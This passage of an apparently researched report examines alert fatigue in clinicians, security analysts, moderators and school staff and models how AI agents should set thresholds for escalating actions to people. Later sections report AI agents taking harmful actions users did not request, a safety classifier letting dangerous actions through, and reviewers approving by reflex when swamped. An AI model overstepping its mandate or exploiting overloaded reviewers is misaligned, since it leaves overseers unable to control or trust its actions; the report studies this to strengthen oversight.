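| **Duplicate drug** | 29% | 82% | 5 |
| **Patient's allergy** | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| **Patient's age** | 79% | 39% | 48 |
| **Drug combination** | 60% | 12% | 53 |
| **Kidney function** | 78% | 12% | 69 |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, although reviewers judged most of the allergy overrides appropriate and most of the kidney overrides inappropriate. If clinicians had weighed each alert on its merits, they should have accepted far more of the kidney alerts. The reviewers may have been too strict about the kidney alerts, or clinicians may have found those alerts more trouble to follow. But we would also expect this pattern if clinicians had learned to dismiss drug alerts in general, including the useful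 ones.

An override can also be correct even if nobody read the alert. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, clinicians overrode all 37,100 alerts in 2017 and 2018 that advised changing a dose because of a patient's kidney function, EHRIntelligence reported. Researchers judged 90.5 percent of those overrides appropriate, the same rate clinicians would have reached by dismissing every alert unread. If that rate held for all the alerts, about 3,500 overrides were inappropriate.

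Clinicians still accept some types of alerts, even under a heavy load of them. In one intensive-care study that Poly and colleagues reviewed, doctors overrode between 84 and 97 percent of alerts about allergies, drug combinations, doses and kidneys, but the same doctors overrode only 2.3 percent of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients.

Inappropriate overrides appear to hurt patients. Five of the 23 studies tracked injuries from drugs, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more injuries. It is harder to establish whether the number of alerts causes those overrides. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than ten. Nurses with more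 alerts may also have had sicker patients and less time, which could have had the same effect.

### False alarms in security teams

A *security operations centre* is a team that watches an organisation's computers for signs of intrusion. Its software compares activity with known patterns of attack, and analysts decide which of the resulting alarms are real. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres. Of the survey respondents, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming and four did not. The 99 percent in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. One survey respondent said that one alert in 100 was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

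Analysts explained that most of these alarms were what they called *benign triggers*, meaning that the software had correctly detected what it was looking for, but the activity was legitimate. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm. The team couldn't switch that alarm off without losing its warning of real attacks. For the person who has to respond, a benign trigger is still a false alarm because the case is harmless, but a more accurate detector won't remove it unless it also has information about the business.

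The distinction may also explain a disagreement between studies. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) found that analysts did not consider false positives a major problem, according to Alahmadi and colleagues. An analyst who counts only software errors as false positives could say that and still spend most of the day on harmless alarms.

Analysts said they needed to know the organisation to judge an alarm. One team investigated a surge of unusual network traffic and traced it to a new security tool that nobody had told them about. Analysts who work for outside customers often have less of this knowledge, because customers may withhold network diagrams or logs. These analysts also fear being blamed or fined for missing something, so they tend to pass doubtful alarms on to the customer. The owner of a small firm that hires such a service may therefore still have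 to check some of the alarms.

Two newer studies used records and tests instead of opinions. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115 million alerts, about 79,000 a day, from four years at the centre that protects an American supercomputing facility. In slides presenting the work, Yang (2024) listed 227 reports of true attacks over 20 years. If attacks were spread evenly, the facility would have had about 45 in the four years, or one for every 2.5 million alerts. One attack can set off many alerts, so this ratio doesn't show what share of alerts came from real attacks, but no team could read that many alerts a day to find about one attack a month.

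In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace and asked whether each indicated a security problem. The employees were right in 83 percent of cases but rarely gave a correct justification. They may have learned to recognise danger without being able to describe it, as experienced people often do. Or they may have been guessing from how such alarms usually turn out, which would fail in an unusual attack. Either way, an analyst who can't explain a correct decision will have trouble turning it into instructions for a shop owner.

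### Why vendors' surveys are weak evidence

Security companies publish much more dramatic figures about ignored alerts, usually from surveys of their potential customers. Urgent Communications' *Security Operations Center (SOC) teams*, for example, reports on a survey by Vectra, which sells threat-detection software. Hundreds of professionals complained that false alarms from their tools were causing burnout and letting real threats through, and a Vectra vice president explained the results. The complaints may be sincere, but Vectra chose the questions and benefits if readers decide their current tools are inadequate.

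The word "ignored" is also ambiguous. It could mean an alert that nobody opened, one that software closed automatically, or one that an analyst read for two seconds and correctly dismissed. Respondents have to choose a meaning and estimate a percentage from memory. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines a clearer measure, the *uninvestigated rate*, as the share of alerts on which nobody made a decision. A team can calculate it from its own records, although someone may have logged a decision without properly reviewing the alert.

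Surveys are especially poor evidence of the effects of alert fatigue. Security Magazine reported that 62 percent of respondents to a 2022 survey on cloud security thought alert fatigue had contributed to staff turnover. Testing that belief would require comparing turnover in teams with many alerts and teams with few, allowing for pay and workload.

Repetition can make such numbers look better supported than they are. GreyNoise, a company that offers to reduce false alarms, states that an analyst wastes 8.4 hours a week on them, but admits that it averaged a few other reports and did no study of its own. Academic papers repeat statistics too. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) cites a study for the figure that security teams ignore 62 percent of alerts, but doesn't explain how anyone measured it.

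### The alarm at Target

The American retailer Target had a warning before attackers stole its customers' card data in 2013. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that the company had installed a $1.6 million malware-detection system from FireEye months earlier. The system detected the attackers' software and raised an alarm. Target's security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to the team in Minneapolis, which took no action.

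The system could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. This was a common choice, because with the function on, a false alarm could delete something the business needed. With it off, the company's protection depended on someone in Minneapolis acting on the alarm.

Alahmadi and colleagues think the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alarm because false ones were so common. That is plausible, but a misunderstanding between the two teams or doubts about a newly installed product could also explain why it did not act. The case shows that an accurate alert can get a trained person's attention and still achieve nothing because the next person does not act.

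### Content moderators: attention and distress

Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules, and software selects many of the posts they see. Like school staff, and more than nurses, they have to work out what someone meant from a short piece of text. Managers can easily measure their speed and accuracy, but both can look good even when a moderator has stopped paying attention.

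In an invented example, a moderator has to review 600 posts in a seven-hour shift, and 12 of them are harmful. The quota allows 42 seconds per post. A moderator who approves everything meets the quota and is right 98 percent of the time, but catches none of the harmful posts. To find out whether attention falls during a shift, an auditor would have to compare catch rates for similar posts early and late in the day.

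Agreement with the software can mislead in the opposite direction. If the software flags 100 posts and only 70 break the rules, a moderator who confirms every flag agrees with it completely and wrongly removes 30 posts. An auditor can detect this automation bias by checking how often the moderator rejects wrong flags, or by having a second person judge the same posts without seeing the software's flags.

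Some of the best-known evidence about moderators concerns distress rather than alert fatigue. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said that disturbing posts had damaged their mental health. The settlement doesn't show how many harmful posts they missed. A quick decision in a moderator's log could mean that they looked away from a violent image in distress or skimmed their four-hundredth harmless post out of boredom. Showing moderators fewer harmless posts would help with boredom but might leave distressed moderators with a higher proportion of violent images.

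School staff who read students' messages about suicide late at night could have both problems. A parent who gets a single alert about their own child may be too frightened to read it properly, even without fatigue from earlier alerts.

### What carries over to lay overseers

Homes, schools and small firms should also see a high share of needless alarms, because danger is rare there too. Lawrence's officials dismissed almost two-thirds of their alerts, a lower share than most of the hospital studies found. Training can't remove this problem, but it may help people cope with it.

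Parents, teachers and small business owners probably won't respond to the alarms that matter as quickly as nurses do. A nurse can often see the patient, has heard the same alarm many times and has learned what usually follows. A parent who reads only that a teenager may be at risk of self-harm has no way to tell an urgent alert from a mistaken one. A shop owner is also unlikely to match the 83 percent accuracy of analysts who judged alarms from a system they worked with every day.

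Lay overseers have knowledge of context that trained staff often lack. Some security analysts had too little information about the organisations they protected, whereas an owner knows the firm's suppliers and a parent may know that their daughter is writing a play about a murder. This knowledge lets lay overseers recognise when an alert has a harmless cause, but only if the alert includes enough detail or they can quickly find out more.

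People without training may also make a different mistake, which is to believe alerts too readily. A doctor who overrides a drug alert has usually already chosen the drug and trusts that choice more than the software. A parent may have no view before the alert arrives, and so may be more inclined to believe it. Override rates of 90 percent therefore poorly predict how many safety alerts parents will dismiss. They are more relevant to the shop owner, who has also decided what to do and sees the request as an obstacle, but gets past it by approving instead of overriding.

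The habit of dismissing useful alerts along with useless ones probably carries over. Doctors had the training to understand why kidney alerts mattered, but still overrode them as often as allergy alerts. An owner who learns that invoice warnings are pointless may well dismiss a warning about a changed bank account too. The alerts about older patients give some reason for optimism, because they stayed credible when many others had not.

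An analyst in a small security team can ask the manager about a doubtful alarm, while an owner working alone at night has no one to ask. But having more people can also cause alerts to be missed. The Target alarm failed in the handoff between two teams, and a school that sends every alert to several people runs a similar risk, because each may assume that someone else is dealing with it. A parent with the only linked account avoids this risk, since they know the alerts are theirs to handle.

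The lack of feedback is a more serious gap. Parents get far less of it than hospital staff do, and even among hospital staff, studies disagree about whether experience reduces alert fatigue. Years of receiving alerts therefore might not teach a parent which ones to trust.

Even trained nurses left one monitor sounding hundreds of alarms an hour and did not turn on a mode that most pacemaker patients needed. A busy parent or business owner will probably also keep an AI system's default settings, even if they work badly, so the defaults matter more than the options for changing them.

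Parents get far fewer alerts than nurses and have a stronger personal reason to respond. Some hospital evidence suggests these differences help. Nurses with only one patient responded faster, and emergency staff answered alarms marked as serious within seconds even when many others were sounding. But a parent also has other notifications, a job and perhaps other children. The studies of trained staff did not compare people with a close personal stake in an alarm to people with none, so how much caring more helps, if at all, is unknown.

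## Setting the threshold to fit the time a person has

A higher risk threshold for escalating decisions to a person can stop more harm than a lower one if the person's attention falls as escalations increase. A shop owner who fears a serious mistake may want an AI agent to ask about anything even slightly risky. The usual rule for setting a threshold supports this when a miss would be much worse than a false alarm, but the rule is based on people examining the hundredth escalation as carefully as the first.

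### The usual rule

The rule is the same one that tells a person whether to act on an alert, but here *p* is the risk of a single case instead of the precision of all alerts. With *F* as the cost of a false alarm and *L* as the loss from a miss, the system should escalate when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*).

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for an alert is a 1/51 chance of harm, or about 2 percent. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.1 percent. This rule works only if the risk scores are accurate, meaning that about one in 50 cases scored at 2 percent turns out to be harmful.

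The rule also assumes that the person stops every harmful case the system escalates, but in practice the person stops only some of them. If the person catches a constant fraction *c* of these cases, escalating a harmful case prevents an average loss of *cL* instead of *L*, and the threshold becomes *F* / (*F* + *cL*). With the same values of 1 for *F* and 50 for *L*, someone who catches half of the harmful cases should see cases with a risk above about 4 percent, and someone who catches a tenth should see only those above about 17 percent.

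Raising the threshold saves the person time, but it can stop more harm only if their catch rate rises when they get fewer escalations.

### When more escalation stops less harm

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term *oversight saturation* for what happens when AI agents produce work faster than people can review it. Reviewers begin to approve by reflex, possibly long before anything visibly goes wrong. Over time, they may also lose the knowledge they need to judge the work.

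A simple model can include this effect by letting the catch rate vary with the load:

harmful cases stopped = harmful cases × sensitivity × catch rate.

Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity from *s*₁ to *s*₂, but the extra escalations reduce the catch rate from *c*₁ to *c*₂. The person then stops fewer harmful cases if *s*₂*c*₂ is less than *s*₁*c*₁, which means when

*c*₂ / *c*₁ < *s*₁ / *s*₂.

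For small changes, escalating more therefore stops less harm if the catch rate falls by a larger percentage than sensitivity rises. For larger changes, a fall of *g* / (1 + *g*) in the catch rate cancels out a proportional gain of *g* in sensitivity. Raising sensitivity from 80 to 95 percent is a gain of about 19 percent, so the change stops less harm overall if the catch rate falls by more than about 16 percent, for example from 90 to 75 percent.

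Sensitivity can't exceed 100 percent, which limits what a lower threshold can add. A system that finds 80 percent of harmful cases can find at most a quarter more, and a 20 percent fall in the catch rate would cancel that gain. The measured declines were larger, at about 70 percent among Anthropic's testers and 37 percent among the students who installed apps. But those figures compare the beginning with the end, while the model uses the average catch rate over all the escalations, which would have fallen less.

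The same reasoning shows whether to send one more escalation. If the case has a risk *p*, the person has a chance *pc* of stopping harm, where *c* is their catch rate with the extra escalation included. But the extra escalation also lowers the catch rate by a small amount *d* for the *A* harmful cases the person is already getting. Sending it is worthwhile when

*p* > (*F* + *AdL*) / (*F* + *cL*).

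The term *AdL* is the loss from distracting the person from the other harmful cases. Under the usual rule, the threshold approaches zero as the loss from a miss grows. Here it approaches *Ad* / *c*, because distraction also does more harm when a miss is worse. So even when a miss would be a disaster, some cases carry too little risk to be worth the person's attention.

### An owner whose agent takes 400 actions a week

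In a hypothetical example, a business owner's agent takes 400 actions a week, such as paying suppliers and answering customers, and four of them are harmful. The agent asks the owner to approve some actions and carries out the rest without asking. The owner catches 90 percent of the harmful ones among these requests if there are no more than 20 requests a week. Each request beyond 20 lowers the catch rate by one percentage point, to a minimum of 10 percent.

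A second, busier owner uses the same agent. This owner also catches 90 percent with up to five requests a week, but the rate falls by four percentage points with each extra request. The table compares four thresholds, and all figures are invented.

| Requests a week | Sensitivity | Precision | First owner's catch rate | Harmful actions the first owner stops | Busier owner's catch rate | Harmful actions the busier owner stops |
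|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **400** | 100% | 1% | 10% | 0.4 | 10% | 0.4 |
| **60** | 95% | 6% | 50% | 1.9 | 10% | 0.4 |
| **20** | 80% | 16% | 90% | 2.9 | 30% | 1.0 |
| **5** | 40% | 32% | 90% | 1.4 | 90% | 1.4 |

The first owner does best with 20 requests a week. If the agent asks about all 400 actions, its requests include every harmful one, but the owner stops fewer of them than if it asked about only five actions.

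Of the four settings, five requests is the best for the busier owner. Eight or nine might be slightly better. The owner would then stop about 1.5 harmful actions a week, if the extra harmful actions were spread evenly among the extra requests.

The usual rule doesn't take an owner's time into account, so it gives both owners the same threshold. It also overloads owners more as they give more weight to misses, because it increases the number of requests. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best of the four settings under the rule is 20 requests, which happens to suit the first owner. At 100 times, the best setting is 60 requests, and the first owner would stop one fewer harmful action a week than with 20. At 2,000 times, the best setting is to ask about everything.

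With a ratio of 1 to 50 and counting distraction, the agent should send the first owner a twenty-first request only if the action's risk is at least 5.7 percent. The usual rule sets that minimum at 2 percent. The 40 actions the agent adds when it goes from 20 to 60 requests have an average risk of only 1.5 percent.

A more accurate agent would help more than any change to the threshold. If it could find 95 percent of the harmful actions with just 20 requests, the first owner would stop 3.4 of them a week instead of 2.9.

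These results depend on how steeply the catch rate falls as the number of requests grows. If the first owner could read all 400 requests and still catch more than 72 percent of the harmful actions, asking about everything would stop the most harm. Nobody has measured this decline for a shop owner.

### A simulation of a reviewer who gets tired

Turan (2026), an independent researcher, simulated this problem in *Oversight Has a Capacity* for AI agents that write software and run commands. Of the 125 possible actions Turan labelled by hand, 42 were safe, 52 needed a person's approval and 31 were ones the agent should never take. Many of the actions were deliberately difficult, such as disguised commands for deleting files.

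An AI model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and the software escalated actions that scored at or above a threshold to a reviewer. The penalty was 1 point for escalating a safe action, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that should have been blocked. The scores separated safe actions from dangerous ones so poorly that, if the reviewer never made a mistake, escalating almost everything gave the lowest penalty.

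Turan then replaced this perfect reviewer with one who gets tired. After *n* escalations, the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action is

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)),

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches everything up to *C* and then loses two percentage points with each escalation. After 40 more, the catch rate stays at 20 percent.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the software escalates everything |
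|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| **25** | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| **50** | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, escalating all the actions let more dangerous ones through than escalating about two-thirds of them. The best settings still sent the reviewer 80 or 90 actions, far over capacity. Two-thirds of the actions in this set were dangerous, so not escalating one was a considerable risk, and even an exhausted reviewer stopped one in five. An owner for whom one action in 100 is harmful has much less to gain from going over capacity, so the percentages in the table are a poor guide for a small firm.

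Turan warns that the fatigue curve is an assumption and that the result follows directly from it. The simulated reviewer also starts out making no mistakes, unlike real people, so the true share of dangerous actions that get through would probably be higher. The simulation suggests that asking the reviewer to check fewer actions makes it harder to hide a dangerous action among routine ones.

The labels are uncertain too. Turan had an AI model label the same 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. The cautious reviewer labeled 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one labeled 87 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Two partners in a firm might disagree as much about which of an agent's actions are risky, and would then need different thresholds even with the same amount of time.

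### Software that learns when to ask

*Learning to defer* is a method of training software to decide which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a person. The simplest approach passes on any case where the software's confidence is low. More advanced versions also estimate how likely the person is to get the case right, since there is little point in asking someone who would do worse than the software. Most of these versions assume the person is equally reliable all day.

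Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026). Their system, FALCON, decides whether to give the person a new case based on the case itself and how many cases it has already given them. It might give the person a hard case in the morning and handle an equally hard one itself in the afternoon.

FALCON learns from simulated people whose accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. After *n* cases, accuracy in the declining phase is

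*w*(*n*) = *b* + (*a* − *b*) / (1 + e^(*k*(*n* − *m*))),

where *a* is the person's best accuracy, *b* the lowest level it approaches, *k* the steepness of the decline and *m* the number of cases at which accuracy is halfway between the two. The designer also sets a minimum and a maximum share of cases for the person. If FALCON goes outside these limits during training, it receives a penalty that grows until it complies.

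Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on four collections of images, averaging accuracy over different ways of dividing the work between person and software. FALCON beat the best competitor by one to three percentage points. On one collection, its lead was less than one point when people stayed accurate and five points when they tired quickly, provided FALCON had trained on the same pattern of fatigue. Keeping track of the workload is therefore most useful for people who tire quickly, as busy owners and parents may well do.

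The researchers also simulated decision-makers using a decline measured in real radiologists, whose detection rate when reading mammograms fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 readings. FALCON still did best. The radiologists' decline was only about 15 percent of their initial rate, much gentler than the testers', so a lower threshold could still be worthwhile for people like them if it raised sensitivity by a fifth.

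Zhang and colleagues assume that every case is equally tiring and that people recover completely between sessions. But a disputed invoice tires a business owner more than a stationery order does, and the owner may start work already tired.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) uses a fixed limit instead of a gradual decline. Its system, DeCCaF, divides fraud alerts among a team of analysts. One part estimates the chance of fraud, another predicts how likely each analyst is to judge a particular case correctly, and a third assigns the cases to minimize the expected cost of errors. No analyst gets more cases in a batch than they can handle. An analyst on holiday has a capacity of zero, and the company doesn't have to retrain the system when they leave or return.

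The test of DeCCaF used a million artificial bank-account applications, 1.1 percent of them fraudulent, and nine simulated analysts. In the main version, a missed fraud cost about 18 times as much as rejecting an honest customer. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4 percent compared with other methods. It assumes that an analyst's accuracy doesn't change with workload, so the results provide little evidence about fatigue.

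A small firm probably couldn't train either system. DeCCaF learned from about 2,900 past decisions per analyst, and an owner who answers 20 requests a week would need almost three years to make that many. But an agent could use both ideas without training. It could count the requests it had sent that day, raise the threshold as the count grew, and send invoice questions to the bookkeeper and stock questions to the owner.

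### Estimating how many escalations a person can handle

To set a limit, someone first has to estimate the person's capacity. Reading the escalation is often the shortest part of the work. Suppose the person has *T* minutes a week, needs *t* minutes to examine each escalation, and has to respond to a share *q* of them, which takes another *r* minutes each time. Their capacity is

*T* / (*t* + *qr*).

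A principal might have two hours a week for alerts and need ten minutes to examine each one. If a third of the alerts require another 90 minutes with the student and the family, alerts take an average of 40 minutes each, and the principal can handle three a week. The principal could handle 12 if alerts only had to be examined.

Greater precision reduces the number of alerts the principal can handle, because a larger share of them need a response. If half of them led to 90 minutes of work, the principal could handle only about two a week. This is still an improvement, since less time goes to false alarms, but a school that buys more precise software also has to reduce the number of alerts.

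An owner also has to fit escalations in among other messages. The owner might have half an hour a day for messages that need a decision. If suppliers, customers and the bank take up 20 minutes of that, ten minutes remain for the agent, enough for ten requests at a minute each. Ten is an upper limit, and the owner should probably start well below it, because habituation to notifications that need no answer can carry over to escalations that look similar.

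Alves and colleagues point out that balancing people's work over a month isn't the same as balancing it daily. An owner who can examine 20 requests a week can't necessarily examine 20 on Monday morning, so they should set the limit for the shortest period in which escalations can pile up.

People are also asleep or at other work for much of the week. Of 14 companies that sell student monitoring to schools, 86 percent advertise that they monitor students around the clock, according to UC San Diego's *Study Finds That School-Based Online Surveillance Companies Monitor Students 24/7*. The study, *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, analysed the companies' websites. A school employee who works 35 hours a week is on duty for about a fifth of the time this software runs.

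In Alberta, Canada, a platform notifies school mental-health staff when a young person reports suicidal thoughts. One participant in *Implementation of an Electronic Mental Health Platform for Youth and Young Adults* pointed out that the school closes at 3:30 p.m. and the local mental-health service at 4:30. Staff feared that a slow response might contribute to a suicide and leave them liable, and that students might wrongly assume someone had seen the notification immediately.

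A payment request can usually wait until morning, but a warning about suicide can't. A higher threshold won't help if nobody is awake to read the warning, so a school needs to know who can answer at 2 a.m. as well as how many alerts its staff can handle in a week.

### Whether anyone can act on a true alert

A well-timed and accurate alert does little good if the person who reads it cannot help. RAND came across this problem in a 2023 report on AI monitoring in schools, republished as *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024). Its researchers interviewed school staff, health-care professionals, advocacy groups and the companies that make the software. Benjamin Boudreaux, one of them, told the Associated Press in a story carried by The Independent that without enough counselors, "issuing more alerts is not actually going to improve suicide prevention".

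The staff shortage also helps explain why schools use the software. Lynsay Ayer, the report's lead author, told Mental Health Weekly (2023) that schools lack staff and that many districts are "reaching for tools" as the risk of suicide grows. Schools with the fewest staff to respond to alerts may therefore be the most likely to buy the software.

Sending students elsewhere may not solve the problem. In a survey of 561 American psychologists, reported in the same issue of Mental Health Weekly, 56 percent had no openings for new patients. Among those with a waiting list, 31 percent said the average wait for a first appointment was over three months. Langreo (2025), in *A Third of Public Schools Require Mental Health Screenings. Then What Happens?*, describes a later RAND survey of 1,019 principals, about 30 percent of whom said their school required mental-health screening. Making sure that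 students got care afterwards was often much harder.

Too many alerts can also take help away from students who are already receiving it. *Implementing a Digital Depression Prevention Program in Australian Secondary Schools* describes schools where screening identified more at-risk students than staff had expected. Some counselors struggled to see them all quickly and often had to cancel existing appointments. An estimate of the burden of false alarms that counts only the time spent reading them would leave out those cancelled appointments.

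The model can include these limits with one more factor, the share of recognised dangers that the person can do something about. Suppose a counselor can take on four new students a week, and the software finds four who need help. Lowering the threshold to find eight would double the number of true alerts but not the number of students the counselor can help. The lower threshold might still be worthwhile if the counselor could tell which four needed help most urgently, or if families could find help elsewhere.

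Schools can estimate this factor from their own records. According to District Administration, RAND advises schools to track false positives, discipline and police involvement after alerts. A school that also recorded the time staff spent on each alert would have most of the numbers it needs to calculate capacity.

### Risks that the person never sees

With a higher threshold, the system will detect some risks without alerting anyone. If one of those cases ends badly, a parent or customer will reasonably ask why no alert was sent. Some evidence from schools supports this objection. Staff and health-care providers told RAND that alerts had identified students at imminent risk of suicide whom no other program at the school would have found, according to K-12 Dive. RAND's researchers thought the alerts might save lives.

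A school that raises its threshold can measure the time it saves, but nobody knows how many such students it would miss. Researchers who had studied the software pointed out in Time that no study had followed up flagged students to see whether they were really at risk, or counted the at-risk students the software failed to flag.

But a person can also see a harmful action and approve it by mistake. In the earlier example, when the agent sends the first owner 60 requests a week, 0.2 harmful actions go unseen and the owner approves another 1.9 by mistake. With 20 requests, 0.8 go unseen but the owner approves only 0.3 by mistake, so the total that gets through falls from 2.1 to 1.1 a week.

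Asking the owner to approve more decisions can make the owner easier to blame without making the firm safer. If an agent asks about everything, the record will show that the owner approved every mistake. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on agents, would record the name of the person who gave each approval, so that they are accountable for approving by reflex. That might encourage people to take more care, but it doesn't give them more time to review. The proposed system also doesn't cover how well people review requests.

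The proposal also suggests setting a maximum escalation rate in advance. If an agent exceeds it, the system would narrow what the agent may do or require a second approver. Most small firms don't have a second approver to spare, but an owner could easily limit an agent to known suppliers after a week with too many requests. No one has tested whether this works better than raising the threshold.

An agent can also refuse or postpone an action instead of asking about it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels of control in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines high-risk tasks. If a business owner never wants the agent to pay a new account, the agent can protect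 the firm by refusing those payments automatically, without needing the owner's attention.

According to the same document, Microsoft's view is that agents should escalate only uncertain or higher-impact actions. An owner can apply this by ranking actions by expected loss, which is the probability of harm multiplied by the amount at stake. A payment with a 1 percent chance of losing €40,000 has an expected loss of €400, while a payment with a 20 percent chance of losing €50 has an expected loss of €10. If the threshold were based on probability alone, the agent would escalate the €50 payment first.

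A strict limit of twenty requests a week would be dangerous, because the twenty-first might be the most serious. The agent should be able to exceed the limit for a severe risk, or hold the action until the owner has time to review it. The owner would have to define "severe" narrowly, or the exceptions would overload the owner again.

Where a missed alert could cost a life, finding more staff may be better than sending fewer alerts. A Colorado school district told EdTech Magazine (2025) that staff typically see students within 30 to 45 minutes of an alert. In one case, staff found a goodbye note that a student had scheduled to send at 3:30 p.m., after leaving school, and got the student help that day. The district was describing its own work and didn't mention any alerts that staff missed, but the case shows that staff can help a student quickly when they have time to respond.

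The objection to a higher threshold is much stronger for parents. They get so few safety alerts that one more would hardly reduce the attention they give the others, so the usual rule fits them better. Meta still has reason to wait for several searches before it alerts a parent, because a false alarm can damage trust, but the risk of overloading parents with safety alerts is a weaker reason to wait. If ChatGPT misses as many crises on new accounts as the Common Sense Media test suggests, its threshold may already be too high. Lowering it would mostly add work for OpenAI's reviewers, who see the cases first, and the company can hire more of them.

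## Filtering, wording and timing the alerts that remain

An owner who can examine twenty requests a week needs an agent that picks the right twenty and presents them in a form the owner can judge. Designers can have the system recheck cases before escalating them and ask fewer questions, each about a bigger decision. They can also change what each message says and when it arrives. Each of these changes has a drawback, usually more missed dangers, more reading or a longer wait.

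### A second check by software

Auto mode, the automated check that stopped far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's paid testers, keeps false alarms low by examining suspicious actions twice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains the steps. Actions that can do little harm, such as reading a file, skip the check. For the rest, an AI model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning through it before deciding. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead it to approve something dangerous.

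| Test cases | Error | First check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' real work** | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| **52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted** | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| **1,000 artificial attempts to leak data** | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes about 95 percent of the false alarms but lets through two to three times as many dangerous actions. The 17 percent figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. An agent that does a shop's accounts could make the same mistake by treating "sort out the overdue invoices" as permission to cancel a debt.

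A filter that misses more harmful actions can still help a person stop more of them by sending fewer requests. In the threshold example, each of the two owners has agents that take 400 actions a week, four of them harmful. If Anthropic's error rates held there, each owner would get about 37 requests a week with the first check alone and about five with both checks. At the invented catch rates from that example, adding the second check would raise the number of harmful actions stopped each week from 2.7 to 3.0 for the first owner and from 0.4 to 3.0 for the busier one.

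When auto mode flags an action, it usually blocks it without asking the user, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. In the example, this would stop 3.3 harmful actions a week without the owner's help, but would also block one or two harmless ones. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and turns to the user, or ends the run if nobody is there to ask. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, an agent would have to take about 5,000 harmless actions to be wrongly blocked 20 times, so a session that reaches that limit probably deserves attention. But Anthropic says the user then goes back to approving actions manually, which its testers did badly. A single message explaining what the agent kept trying to do might work better.

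Anthropic also compared sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. The AI took a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the gap may arise because people who approve manually do riskier work. When Anthropic extended auto mode to most Claude apps in October 2026, it noted that its published data covered only Claude Code, so auto mode's error rates for payments and customer emails are unknown. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to critical computer systems themselves.

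*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested a similar filter on people who resemble lay overseers, excluding anyone who worked in the software industry. Seven of the AI agent's 18 actions went beyond what the participants had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group of 34 people had to decide whether to allow every action. Another group of 44 was asked about only ten actions, which an AI model had chosen and which included all seven unrequested ones. The first group blocked 60 percent of the unrequested actions and the second blocked 54 percent.

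Cutting the requests from 18 to 10 therefore didn't make people better at stopping the extra actions, though the session may have been too short for fatigue to matter. Some participants may also have welcomed these actions, since most let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight.

### A human reviewer before the lay person

Hospitals sometimes have pharmacists review drug alerts, much as OpenAI has reviewers check possible crises before it notifies a parent. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a teaching hospital where doctors overrode 88.2 percent of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug combinations. Pharmacists reviewed some of those overrides and made a recommendation in 3.2 percent of the cases they reviewed. Doctors accepted 79.2 percent of the recommendations, or about 25 for every 1,000 overrides reviewed.

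Doctors accepted most of the pharmacists' advice after dismissing most of the software's, probably because the pharmacists raised only the cases that mattered. To do this, the pharmacists read nearly 1,000 cases that led to no message. *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System* reports that, for another pharmacy team, 28.6 percent of all alerts and 44.8 percent of the critical ones proved relevant, so most alerts, even critical ones, would have wasted a doctor's time.

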